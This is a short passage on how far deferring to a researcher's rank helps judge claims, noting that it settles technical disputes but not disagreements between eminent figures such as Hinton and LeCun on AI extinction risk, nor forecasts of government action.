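Rank is most useful for judging a technical claim within a person's own research. If Hinton and an unknown blogger disagree about why a network fails to learn, Hinton is more likely to be right. A large difference in rank can also expose someone who claims a scientific standing they don't have. Rank is much less useful for comparing two eminent people. Hinton and LeCun are both at the top of the machine-learning rankings but disagree about extinction risk, so a reader can't settle that question by deferring to rank. Rank is also much less useful for forecasting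 what governments will do, and it can mislead when a field has long ignored the question.
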